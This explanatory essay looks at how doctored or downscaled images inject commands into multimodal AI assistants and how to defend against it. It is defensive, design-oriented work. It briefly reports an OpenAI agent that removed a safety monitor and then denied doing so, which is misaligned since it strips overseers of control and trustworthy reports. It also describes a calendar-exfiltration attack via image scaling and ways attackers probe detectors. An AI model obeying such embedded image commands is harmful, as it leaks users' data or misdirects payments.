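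In one demonstration, a picture uploaded to Google's command-line tool for Gemini caused it to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image that the model received, and its calendar connection was set to approve every action without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, displayed only the harmless full-size version.

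Suppose an assistant warns its user about such a command. The user enlarges the original, finds nothing, and reasonably concludes that the assistant made it up, as assistants sometimes do. The warning is correct, but to make it convincing, the assistant would have to show the shrunken image, with the command visible, next to the original.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that a system never needs to shrink them. If the system must transform an image, it should show the user exactly what the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The firm advises against simply looking for the safest way to shrink images, because the problem isn't confined to the methods it tested.

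A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, so it wouldn't protect a blind user or an assistant that sorts attachments overnight. The firm therefore considers secure system design the strongest defence. In particular, text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. That rule would have stopped the calendar theft even if neither the model nor the user had noticed the command, provided the user refused the unexpected request to send the data.

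### Should anyone rely on an assistant to speak up?

The simplest argument for voicing doubt is honesty. Someone told only "20 mg" will assume the assistant could read the label. If it was guessing, the answer misleads them even when it is right. Users also often know things the assistant doesn't. An accounts clerk may remember that a supplier moved to another bank last month, which would settle a doubt that image analysis couldn't.

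Critics object to relying on this because the model itself may be compromised, and an attack that fools it can also stop it from reporting anything. Models can also give false accounts of their own actions. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

This is a strong reason not to treat an assistant's silence as a sign of safety, but its warnings can still be useful. Developers can also display the result of a separate check outside the assistant's reply, where an embedded instruction can't make the model omit it. Assistants should also be careful with warnings they find in an input, because an attacker could have written them. A doctored invoice might contain a notice that fraudsters have targeted this supplier and that customers should call the number below. An assistant that passed on this advice would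 send its user to the fraudster, so it should never take the method for checking an input from the input itself.

Visible warnings can also help attackers improve their attacks. Suppose a detector misses 7% of doctored images, and a fraudster tests 20 versions of an image on their own account. If the misses are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one version gets through, and the fraudster would then know to send the victim a version that drew no warning.

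Hiding the warning would offer limited protection, because the fraudster could still observe whether the assistant made the payment, or train a substitute detector to practise on, as Carlini and Wagner did. Honest users would also lose the explanation. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting repeated attempts and withholding the exact suspicion score. Citing evidence from the document's content also reveals less than giving a score. A fraudster who replaced an account number learns little from being told that it changed, though they do learn that the assistant compares it with earlier invoices.

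The third objection is that limits on the system protect the user even when nothing seems wrong. If an assistant takes account numbers only from a company's approved supplier list, a false number on an invoice can't redirect the payment, however convincing the picture is and however badly the model misreads it. Under the 2025 Spec, an agent's permissions should likewise limit which tools it can use and how much money it can spend, and set a time after which it must stop.

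Such limits don't cover every case. A supplier list doesn't help with a new supplier, or with an invoice that has the right account number but an inflated amount. If the assistant asks for confirmation at every step, users may get into the habit of approving everything, as OpenAI warns. A confirmation request that explains what is unusual gives them a reason to read it.

More importantly, restricting an assistant's actions doesn't protect users from false beliefs. If a doctored photograph makes a shopping assistant describe a scratched phone as new, the buyer may make a bad purchase even though the assistant only answered a question and made no payment that could be blocked. The buyer's protection has to come from better perception, a separate check or doubt expressed in the answer. Strict limits should come first for an assistant that can move money, but when an assistant only describes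 pictures, protecting users depends much more on what it says.

### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose a small firm's assistant receives a photographed invoice for £3,840 from a regular supplier. The account number differs from the one on earlier invoices, and its last four digits sit slightly lower than the rest of the line.

A vague hedge might read, "This image may have been altered. Please check the details carefully before paying." The warning is reasonable, but the user doesn't know which details to check or what to compare them with. They may see that the supplier's name and the total on the invoice are right, and pay the fraudster.

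A more useful report would be: "I haven't paid this invoice. The account number ends in 4471, but on this supplier's last six invoices it ended in 2086. The new digits also look slightly out of line, though the photo could have caused that. If someone has changed the number, £3,840 would go to the wrong account and could be hard to recover. Could you ring the supplier on the number in your records, not the one on the invoice?"

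The report begins with what the assistant has done, so the user knows that no money has left the account. It then gives the strongest evidence, which the user can check in a few seconds by opening an old invoice. The position of the digits is weaker evidence, because a crease or an error by the vision encoder could explain it. Models can also give unreliable visual reasons for their suspicions, as they did with the "too smooth" skin in the portrait test, so the assistant shouldn't base its case on the digits' position.

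The report also doesn't call the invoice fraudulent, and some invented figures show why. Suppose 1 in 10,000 invoices is fraudulent and always has a new account number, while honest suppliers change accounts on 1 in 200 invoices. There are then about 50 honest invoices with a new number for every fraudulent one, so the chance of fraud is only about 2%. If misaligned digits are ten times as common on altered invoices as on honest ones with a new number, the chance rises to about 17%. That easily justifies a phone call before paying £3,840, but the supplier has most likely just changed accounts.

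The assistant could state the 17% only if it had reliable figures for its own users. Otherwise a percentage would suggest more precision than the assistant has, and "this doesn't match your records" is clearer and easier to check.

The best next step depends on the cause of the doubt. If glare hid two digits of the account number, the assistant should ask for another photograph taken at a different angle. Another photograph wouldn't help if the invoice itself had been altered, because it would show the same false number. If the image contained a command to pay immediately and tell nobody, the assistant should quote the command and say that it hasn't obeyed it. If this were the supplier's first invoice, the assistant should say that there is no earlier account number to compare and suggest confirming the details through a contact the firm found independently.

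Once the supplier confirms the change by phone, the user can approve the payment and have the assistant save the new number. The assistant should not save the number before then, or next month's fraudulent invoice would match the records.
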